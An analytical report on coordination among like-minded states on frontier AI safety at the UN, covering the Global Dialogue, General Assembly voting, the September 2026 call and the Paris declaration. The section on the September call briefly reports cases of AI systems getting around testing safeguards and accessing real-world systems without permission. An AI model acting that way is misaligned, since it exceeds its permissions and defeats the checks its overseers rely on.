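# Coordination among like-minded states in universal forums on AI governance

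## The universal forums on AI and how they decide

Since 2025, the United Nations has had a forum on artificial intelligence (AI) governance that is open to every state. Some of the states that attend hold similar views on the safety of the most advanced systems, and they often want to agree on a position before they meet the rest. UN diplomats routinely coordinate this way on other subjects. How much such coordination can achieve on AI depends on what universal forums are allowed to do and how they make decisions.

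Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier AI safety means preventing severe harm from these systems. It is narrower than the "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI of UN texts, a phrase that also covers ordinary software.

A universal forum is an international body or process in which every state may take part, such as the UN General Assembly, which has 193 members. A caucus is a group of states that meets within a larger forum to agree on positions before or during its negotiations. For example, Brazil, Germany, India and Japan form the Group of Four, a caucus on Security Council reform. Japan spoke for all four in the General Assembly on 26 August 2025, according to the UN meeting summary *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

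A club is a separate body with restricted membership that works outside the universal forum. One example is the Group of Seven (G7), made up of large advanced economies. The French hosts of its June 2026 summit at Évian brought in executives from several AI companies and involved five partner countries, India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Other states had no right to attend. The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations there on their own authority, whereas a caucus still needs the forum in which it sits to adopt its position.

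### What resolution 79/325 created

Until recently, most international work on AI governance took place in clubs and regional bodies. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries were party to none of the significant initiatives and only seven, all developed, were party to every one. Lennon (2025), in *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*, cites these figures to show the gap that the new UN bodies are meant to fill. In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that included creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. After negotiations facilitated by Costa Rica and Spain, the UN General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

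The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and candidates must disclose any conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

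The Panel's task is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual summary report, with thematic briefs where it sees a need. The Assembly wanted the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may describe a danger and assess the evidence for it, but may not tell governments what to do. It also has no power to inspect a developer or demand access to a model. When its co-chairs presented the preliminary report in July 2026, they declined to make policy recommendations, saying, according to Tanner and colleagues, that doing so would politicise the Panel's evidence. The Panel did report that the United States holds roughly 75 percent and China 15 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind what the agents can do.

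The Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance is the political half of the arrangement. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, and brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. The resolution lists seven subjects for it:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, meaning the computing power, skills and access that developing countries lack
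- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Frontier AI is not listed by name, so a state that wants to raise it has to do so under the first heading, or perhaps the sixth.

The Dialogue may discuss these subjects, but it produces no binding outputs. Its two co-chairs write a summary of each session, and governments do not negotiate the wording. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that this lowers the summary's political weight. A group of like-minded states therefore has no draft to amend at an ordinary session, but it can make statements and hope that the co-chairs include them in the summary.

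The second session is an exception, and the provision for it is the most important one in the resolution for any group that wants to coordinate. The session's co-chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result goes into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly will hold during its 82nd session, opening in September 2027, so governments have something to bargain over. The resolution contains no rule for how they should reach agreement, but a text that a large minority rejected would hardly count as a common understanding.

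The same review may decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. The text is less definite, since the Assembly decided to hold the Dialogue every year, named the venues for 2026 and 2027, and left the terms of reference open to reconsideration afterwards.

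In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly confined the resolution and the activities of both the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". Delegates may discuss how a company tests a new model for dangerous abilities but not, within this mandate, how an army uses that same model. The boundary is awkward for frontier AI because general-purpose systems have no fixed use, and attackers and defenders can both use a model that is skilled at finding software flaws. Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the first session, but the Dialogue has no authority to take up the subject.

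### The first session, in Geneva

The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, with Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, and Rein Tammsaar, her Estonian counterpart, as co-chairs. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the event's official page, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the same number of countries and reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one speaker puts the number of participants at more than 4,000. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The higher figures may count registrations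 instead of arrivals. On any of these counts, a couple of dozen UN members stayed away, but the forum is still universal because its universality depends on whether states may attend.

The large powers took part in different ways. The United States was represented at working level by an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Union called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. States also differed on human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to them in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all invoked them. These divisions do not follow the usual split between rich and poor countries.

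Six months of consultations before the meeting brought in more than 1,500 written submissions. According to the UN's account, carried in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group of contributors to put capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, put safety first. In more than 500 submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue after July.

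This ranking supports only limited conclusions. Anyone could send a submission, so the sample is not representative, and "safety" here covers far more than severe harm from frontier systems. A government that ranks capacity-building first does not necessarily oppose safety, either. The result is still awkward for states whose first concern is frontier AI, because only governments vote in the Assembly, and as a group they ranked something else first. The companies and researchers who share the concern can speak in the Dialogue.

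The co-chairs' summary is consistent with this. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which López and Tammsaar saw "emerging convergence": AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access; divides in computing power, data and skills persist and call for investment and cooperation; human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so the UN, with its universal membership, has a distinctive role as convener. Severe harm from frontier AI is not a separate area. Safe and trustworthy AI had its own place on the Geneva agenda, so its absence from the four areas is evidence of what the co-chairs thought delegations were close to agreeing on, but little evidence of what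 they discussed.

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors to the UN, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea, as its co-chairs. The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) links Cha's appointment to South Korea's ambition to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The co-chairs will have more to do than their predecessors because they will also run the consultations on common understandings.

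### How the General Assembly decides

The Dialogue hosts discussions and the Panel produces reports, but only the General Assembly can adopt a UN resolution on AI, or renew, change or close the two bodies. It can adopt a text in two ways.

The first is consensus, which means that the text passes without a vote because no state formally objects. A state that dislikes a text can explain its reservations from the floor and still let it through. A state that objects can ask for a vote, but it has no veto and can be outvoted. On 26 August 2025, resolution 79/325 passed by consensus. At the same meeting, the United States asked for a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's choice, on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. The United States lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. AI texts can also be put to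 a vote, as one was in February 2026.

Article 18 of the UN Charter (*Chapter IV*) gives each member of the General Assembly one vote, whatever its population and however many AI developers it hosts. "Important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security, the admission of new members and budgetary questions, need two-thirds of the members present and voting. All other questions need only a simple majority of those present and voting. According to a UN legal opinion, the Assembly cannot change these majorities, because they are part of the Charter, but it may decide that further categories of question need two-thirds. A general text on civilian AI would ordinarily need only a simple majority.

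The words "present and voting" matter more than they seem to. Under the Assembly's rules they cover only members that vote yes or no. A member that abstains counts as not voting, just as if its seat were empty. Suppose that all 193 members may vote on a text about testing frontier models, and that the same 60 support it in both of these cases:

| | Yes | No | Abstain | Absent | Votes that count | Needed for a simple majority | Needed for two-thirds |
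|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 60 | 40 | 70 | 23 | 100 | 51 (passes) | 67 (fails) |
| Case B | 60 | 20 | 90 | 23 | 80 | 41 (passes) | 54 (passes) |

In case A, the text passes as an ordinary question with the support of less than a third of the membership, but it would fail as an important question. In case B, the sponsors gain no additional votes in favour but persuade 20 opponents to abstain, which is enough for the text to pass even as an important question. Groups that want to pass a text spend much of their effort persuading opponents to abstain, which is much easier than persuading them to vote in favour.

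Sponsors nonetheless tend to prefer consensus to winning a vote, because Assembly resolutions are recommendations that do not bind states. The Assembly does have authority over the UN itself: it approves the budget, decides how much each member must pay and can create new bodies. Resolution 79/325 contains provisions of both sorts. The Assembly *established* the Panel, and it *encouraged* states and companies to help pay for the work, which they may decline to do. If a later resolution called on governments to test frontier models before release, each government could ignore it. Its force would depend on how many states felt committed to it, and a text adopted over the objections of the countries where the developers are based would not commit the governments that matter most. A reluctant state can therefore offer to let a text pass without a vote in return for weaker wording, and the sponsors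 have to judge whether consensus is worth the concession.

### Other universal bodies, and the AI summits

Two UN agencies with nearly universal membership also work on AI, and both belong to the joint secretariat that supports the Dialogue. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) works on technical standards, including benchmarks for AI systems, and holds the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. In July 2025 it ran its own "AI Governance Dialogue", separate from the Assembly's. According to the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025), participants came from around 170 countries. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, deals mainly with ethics. In 2021 its members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is also non-binding.

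A universal organisation can also house a selective body. In July 2026 the ITU's Secretary-General, Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore, the heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Most of the ITU's member states have no seat on it.

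The AI summits are not universal, however many states attend, because the host government decides whom to invite. The United Kingdom held the first summit, on frontier AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the closing declaration, as did the European Union. South Korea, France and India have since hosted summits, and Switzerland will host one in 2027. The series has no charter, standing membership or voting rule, so a state that is not invited has no rule or body to appeal to. Even if one host invited every state, the next could invite only a few.

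At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, Guterres promised that it would complement the work of the G7 and other existing bodies, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. How the Dialogue will fit with the summits remains unsettled. In *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, complained of "a glaring lack of clarity" on this point. Resolution 79/325 does not mention the summits. States' summit commitments enter an Assembly text only if some of those states propose them there and persuade the others to accept them.

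## What makes states like-minded on frontier AI safety

Like-minded states hold similar positions on an issue and choose to coordinate on it. Diplomats often use the phrase more loosely, as a polite name for Western democracies or allies of the United States. This does little harm when those governments agree, but they disagree on frontier AI. In late 2026, two groups of governments signed joint texts on the safety of the most advanced systems. The United States signed neither text, while Bahrain, a monarchy whose king appoints the government, signed both.

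### Four tests of like-mindedness

A government that wanted to assemble a like-minded group could choose its partners in at least four ways.

A coalition on frontier AI safety could invite democracies. Governments that answer to voters and courts tend to want similar limits on the use of AI, and they can check one another's promises more easily because journalists and opposition parties also monitor them. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, is based on a similar idea.

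A state looking for like-minded partners on frontier AI safety could invite its military allies. A laboratory's test results on a model's ability to break into computer networks may be too sensitive to publish, but allies already have channels for sharing secrets. NATO, with 32 members, is the obvious example of such an alliance.

The organiser could instead select states by a shared view of the risk, inviting any government that believes frontier AI could cause severe harm, whatever its political system or alliances.

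The organiser could instead look for states that host no leading developer. These states depend on systems built by foreign companies, over which they have little direct authority. According to Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies in this position can adopt foreign systems and accept that the states controlling them may restrict the service or withhold the best capabilities, or they can limit adoption and risk falling behind economically and militarily. The memo proposes that these "AI bridge powers" pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models together. A group formed on this basis might therefore want more frontier developers, which would not obviously make frontier AI safer.

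The table applies the four tests to ten states and shows which of them signed the two texts of 2026.

| State | Democracy | NATO member | Has endorsed a joint warning about frontier AI | Hosts no leading developer | Signed in September | Signed in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
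| United Arab Emirates | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| China | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Some of these entries depend on how the criteria are defined. Singapore holds regular elections, but one party has won all of them since independence. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. France counts as hosting no leading developer only if Paris-based Mistral AI is considered to be behind the frontier.

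None of the four tests predicts who signed. Every state in the table passes the test on joint warnings, including the United States and China, which pass because they endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. According to the UK government, the countries that endorsed it agreed that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse of frontier AI or from unintended problems in controlling it. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also endorsed it. Governments of many kinds have therefore agreed, at least on paper, that frontier AI could pose substantial risks, but not on whether to respond with company promises, national laws or an international body. States that want to coordinate at the UN need to agree on the response as well as the risk.

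Defining like-minded states as those that host no leading AI developer is also too broad. If only the United States and China host such developers, 191 of the UN's 193 members qualify. The definition may help explain why those two did not join a text, but it cannot explain why Kenya signed in September and India did not.

### The September 2026 call

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on frontier AI. Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that he was responding to concerns from people inside AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The signatories pointed to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and accessed real-world systems without permission.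 The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) links this part of the statement to the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The full text and the list of signatories are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders made three requests, each to a different audience:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
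2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

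The request to companies is incomplete, because a company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors and the leaders did not name the authority that should. The second request includes something for developing countries, in line with the priority governments gave to capacity-building before the Geneva session. The third is the most ambitious, although the word "explore" implies little commitment. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The text is vaguer, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. Guterres welcomed the call.

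The Finnish list has 22 names but only 20 states, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Eleven of the states are in Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American or Caribbean state is on the list, and neither is France. Press counts vary, partly because some reporters count leaders and others count countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the Commission on the copy the Dutch government published a day later, perhaps because Finland appears twice.

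The democracy test would have excluded Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates on any usual definition, and left Singapore and Türkiye open to dispute. The alliance test would have fit the 20 states less well. Eleven of them belong to NATO, but Ireland and Moldova are neutral and Kazakhstan belongs to a military alliance led by Russia. The three NATO members with nuclear weapons, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, did not sign.

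The 20 states have all said publicly that the UN's members should consider a new institution for frontier AI. This shared position on a remedy meets the first half of the definition of like-mindedness, but it is weaker evidence for the second half, the choice to coordinate. The leaders did not agree to meet again, vote together or take a joint position into the Global Dialogue. A government gives up little by signing a non-binding statement, and some may have signed for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting access to foreign technology or a good relationship with the sponsors. An organiser could use the list of signatories to decide whom to invite to a caucus, but no caucus existed yet.

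Singapore's later conduct suggests that it took the call seriously when it signed it. A few days after the launch, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that members should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). A framework convention is a treaty that sets general obligations and leaves the details to later agreements, as the UN's climate convention does. Balakrishnan also suggested an international institution for common technical standards. His proposals go further than the call, yet a group that strictly limited membership to democracies might not have invited Singapore.

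China did not sign, but in the same week its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should soon form a consensus-based global framework for AI governance. China is therefore closer than the United States to the September signatories on whether the UN should have a role. China and the signatories may differ widely on what that role should include, since Fu spoke of aligning development strategies and technical standards, while the signatories spoke of testing and verification.

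### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a video meeting with about 50 participants, including national leaders, researchers and the heads of AI companies. The meeting produced a declaration, which the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

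The list of signatories grew within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies and four people from civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel but signed for LawZero, his research organisation. The Dutch copy, dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states. It lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither list includes Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

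Five of the nine states had also signed in September: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The other 15 September signatories, including Germany and Singapore, are missing. The guest list is a simpler explanation for this than a split. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the Élysée named the leaders of eight countries as participants, in addition to France, and no official representative of the European Union. Those eight countries and France are the nine states on the Dutch list. Germany's absence therefore reflects who joined the meeting and is weak evidence of what Germany thinks of the text. The declaration remains open to new signatures.

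The contents of the two texts differ more than their subjects do.

| | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 states and the European Commission | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch list |
| Testing of models | Mandatory before deployment, with sufficient access for independent evaluators | Developers support independent evaluation where appropriate and consistent with existing practice |
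| Source of safety standards | Governments and regional organisations, and possibly an international institution | National authorities, supported by common technical standards |
| Shutting down models | Not mentioned | Developers keep the means to shut down models within their control |
| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Shared reporting, common classification and early warning |
| New international body | UN members explore creating one | None, though signatories may explore a cooperation mechanism for reporting |

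The Paris signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It covers misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control over a model. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and risk assessments. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

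This is more useful than the September call in two respects. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the systems in question, signed it. Their promise about shutdown mechanisms also covers training and internal use, so it applies before a model reaches the public, whereas the September request for testing concerns deployment.

The text is weaker in other respects. It does not contain the phrase "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and a developer could claim to honour the clause on independent evaluation without changing its current practice. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions. The text may be weaker partly because companies were among the signatories, and a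 text that needs their agreement cannot demand much more than they are ready to accept.

The largest difference for coordination at the UN is that the Paris signatories did not repeat the September call's third request, for a new institution, although they cited the call among the efforts they were building on. Safety standards are to come from "competent national authorities" instead. This may have made the text easier for Japan to accept. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to put AI at the centre of the United Kingdom's G20 presidency in 2027, which would take the subject to a forum with limited membership rather than to the General Assembly. Neither government's signature in Paris is evidence that it would support a UN institution.

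Even the nine may not have endorsed the same text. The Canadian copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need immediate results, and the Dutch copy adds verification. The September signatories also proposed verification as one of the functions of an international institution, so a group that wanted to make the Paris text its common position at the UN would have to agree on which version to use.

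### The United States as the hard case

The United States is a democracy, a NATO member and home to most leading developers, and its officials speak of working with like-minded nations on AI. But it opposes what the September signatories most wanted the UN to explore. President Donald Trump promised the General Assembly in September 2026 that he would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, The Irish Times reports. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". In February, the United States had voted against appointing the Scientific Panel's members.

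The administration has a reason for this beyond a general dislike of the UN. After meeting Xi Jinping, Trump told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI because the United States was far ahead, and a country in the lead does not open itself up to others. On this view, an international institution with verification powers would slow the leader down and expose its work to rivals. Trump had also vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. A government can hold this position and still accept that frontier AI is dangerous. At the same summit, the two presidents agreed on a hotline to warn each other of high-risk AI incidents, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in Macron's video meeting, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. The disagreement with the September signatories is mostly about who should have authority over the developers.

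The United States coordinates with other states on a different basis. Pax Silica, an initiative it launched in 2025, aims to secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical raw materials. Fourteen countries had joined by the time Norway did, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Among the members, Finland and Australia signed the September call, but India, Japan and Israel did not. Qatar, which is not a democracy, is also a member. Finland and Norway are therefore like-minded with the United States on supply chains but disagree with it about a UN institution, and they have not had to choose between the two.

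Organisers of a caucus of democracies on frontier AI safety would have difficulty deciding whether to admit the United States. If every democracy may join, the United States has a strong claim to a seat, and a caucus that works by agreement would have to drop the proposal for a UN institution, which the United States opposes. If the organisers exclude the United States because of its policy, they are choosing members by their position on the issue, with democracy as an additional condition. They would then need to explain why that condition is worth keeping if it excludes Singapore.

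### A group of democracies or a group formed around the issue

Those who favour democracies answer that severe harm could come from an accident or from a government that uses frontier AI to dominate its neighbours or its own citizens. On this view, it matters a great deal which states have the most capable systems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made an argument of this kind in his September 2026 essay on slowing the pace of development. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* notes that he paired the slowdown with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. His aim was to keep the lead of democracies "as large as possible". A caucus that included autocracies could hardly adopt that aim.

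Trust is another reason. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke in October 2026 for a group defined by democracy. In March he had signed a joint statement on AI and digital sovereignty with his Norwegian counterpart, Karianne Tung. The Norwegian government's *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI* (2026) quotes Tung on working with "trusted allies such as Canada". States that exchange details of a model's dangerous abilities need to be confident about how the recipient will use them. Democratic institutions also make some promises easier to check. For example, the Paris signatories promised to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and outsiders can check this more easily in a country with independent courts and newspapers.

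Supporters of a group formed around the issue point out that a dangerous model can do damage in any country, whatever the political system of the country where it was built. Balakrishnan said that collective action protects the "global commons" best when states agree on it through an inclusive process. Stubb and Støre similarly left their statement open to the leaders of other countries and set no political condition for signing. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, an opinion article published after the New Delhi summit of February 2026, argues that each of the two powers can use the other's acceleration as an excuse for its own, so safety leadership has to come from middle powers such as India, Brazil and Canada. A group that presented itself as the democratic side of that rivalry would find it harder to provide that leadership. Beijing dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering,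 and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War playbook.

The weakness of the issue-based approach is that states may agree on little more than wording. The September signatories demanded "human direction, oversight and control", which may mean accountability to the public in Norway and control by the state in Kazakhstan. They did not have to address any such difference because they were only asking others to explore an institution. They would have to address it if they began to draft that institution's powers, since a body with access to the most capable models could be used for surveillance as well as safety. Broad agreement may also not lead to support for controls. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but three years later neither signed a call for controls.

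The choice depends on what the group is for. A state that wants to exchange sensitive test results needs only a few partners, and has good reason to prefer those with independent courts and a record of keeping secrets. Getting the General Assembly to consider a new institution takes votes from many kinds of government, and a democracy test would exclude some of the governments that have already come forward. Canada has pursued both approaches. It signed the September call alongside Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates a few weeks before its minister argued for a group of democracies, and in November it signed the Paris declaration with Bahrain.

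## Regional groups and negotiating blocs at the UN

The 20 states behind the September call already coordinate at the UN, but in different groups. Eight belong to the European Union, five belong to the Group of 77 and China (G77), and five take part in the looser JUSCANZ group. Kazakhstan and Moldova belong to none of the three. A caucus on frontier AI would therefore draw its members from groups that have their own positions on AI, and some of those groups expect their members to defend those positions.

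### Five groups that share out seats

The UN uses five regional groups of member states to distribute elected seats and posts. The groups grew out of informal understandings in the 1940s, and the General Assembly began to write the distribution into resolutions in 1957. Governments in each group discuss who should stand for election. They often put forward only as many candidates as the group has seats, which leaves the rest of the Assembly little choice.

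| Regional group | Members | Elected seats on the Security Council | Seats on the Human Rights Council | Signatories of the September 2026 call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Western European and Others | 28 | 2 | 7 | 11 |

The groups' members total 192 because the United States belongs to none of them. It attends meetings of the Western European and Others Group (WEOG) as an observer, and the UN counts it with that group in elections. Other states without a group have been at a disadvantage. Israel, which could not join the Asian group, had little prospect of election to UN bodies until WEOG admitted it in 2000, at first temporarily and only in New York.

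The negotiators of resolution 79/325 considered using the regional groups to fill the new AI bodies. The first full text, the "zero draft" of March 2025, survives in a copy that the CCIA (2025), an association of technology companies, published with its own edits merged in. In that copy, the General Assembly elects a 40-member advisory committee, with eight seats for each of the five regional groups. This would have given African states roughly one seat for every seven members and Eastern European states one for every three. The final resolution requires geographical balance only in general terms.

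WEOG rarely agrees on substantive positions, which limits its use as a caucus of democracies, even though most of its members are wealthy and democratic. Fifteen of its 28 members belong to the EU and agree their positions there, together with the 12 EU states from other regional groups. The other 13, including Norway, New Zealand, Türkiye and Israel, have no common foreign policy. A WEOG position on AI would have to suit both the EU and the United States, and the EU states could hardly reopen a compromise they had just reached among themselves.

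The Western European and Others Group formed in 1957, largely because the other regions had formed groups of their own. Canada considered applying to the Latin American group, and Australia and New Zealand considered applying to the Asian one.

### The blocs that negotiate substance

A negotiating bloc is a standing group of states that takes common positions on substantive issues. The EU, with 27 members, is the most tightly organised. CANZ consists of Canada, Australia and New Zealand, one of which often delivers a statement for all three.

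JUSCANZ takes its name from Japan, the United States and the CANZ countries (Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Norway, Switzerland, South Korea, Israel, Türkiye and others also take part, and the United Kingdom joined in 2021, after leaving the EU. Participants update one another on negotiations and warn of problems in drafts, but nobody expects them to reach a common position, so JUSCANZ is not a negotiating bloc in the strict sense. Norway and the United States can therefore both take part while disagreeing about a UN institution for frontier AI.

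The African Group is a regional group that also works as a negotiating bloc. Its members agree on candidates, exchange views, build common positions and issue joint statements. They also belong to the G77. Seventy-seven developing countries founded the G77 in 1964, and it now has more than 130 members. It is called the "Group of 77 and China" because China supports the group but does not count itself as a member. A different country chairs the G77 each year and reads out its statements. Iraq was chair in 2025 and Uruguay in 2026. The chair can leave the detailed bargaining to another country. When resolution 79/325 was adopted, the Group of 77 (2025) thanked Kenya for representing it throughout eight months of negotiation.

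None of these arrangements comes close to including all democracies.

| Arrangement | Members | Common position on substance | Examples of democracies outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEOG | 28 | Rarely | Japan, South Korea, Estonia, Uruguay, Ghana |
| EU | 27 | Usually | Norway, United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Uruguay |
| CANZ | 3 | Often | All the others |
| JUSCANZ | About 15, varying by forum | Not expected | Germany, Estonia, Uruguay, Ghana |
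| African Group | 54 | Often | Every democracy outside Africa |
| G77 and China | More than 130 | Usually | Japan, South Korea, Mexico, every EU member |

Mexico is the country in the table with the weakest ties to a bloc. It left the G77 in the 1990s, it is not in the EU, and it joins JUSCANZ only case by case, in the Assembly's economic committee. Uruguay and Ghana belong to the G77, where they must reach agreement with Cuba and Iran. A caucus of democracies would bring countries like these together with Germany and Japan, which no existing bloc does.

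A state that belongs to a bloc can still speak for itself. When the Scientific Panel's co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June 2026, the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) aligned itself with Uruguay's statement for the G77 and Saudi Arabia's for the Arab League, then added a few national points that neither statement had covered.

### How the EU arrives at one voice

The EU's ability to act as a bloc depends on two legal texts. Article 34 of the Treaty on European Union requires member states to coordinate in international organisations and uphold the Union's positions there. This duty binds the 27 member states but does not give the EU the right to speak at the UN. That right comes from General Assembly resolution 65/276, which passed on 3 May 2011 by 180 votes to none, with two abstentions. A first attempt had failed in September 2010, when the Assembly voted 76 to 71, with 26 abstentions, to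 postpone the debate. Several opponents feared that a group of states would gain privileges meant only for individual states.

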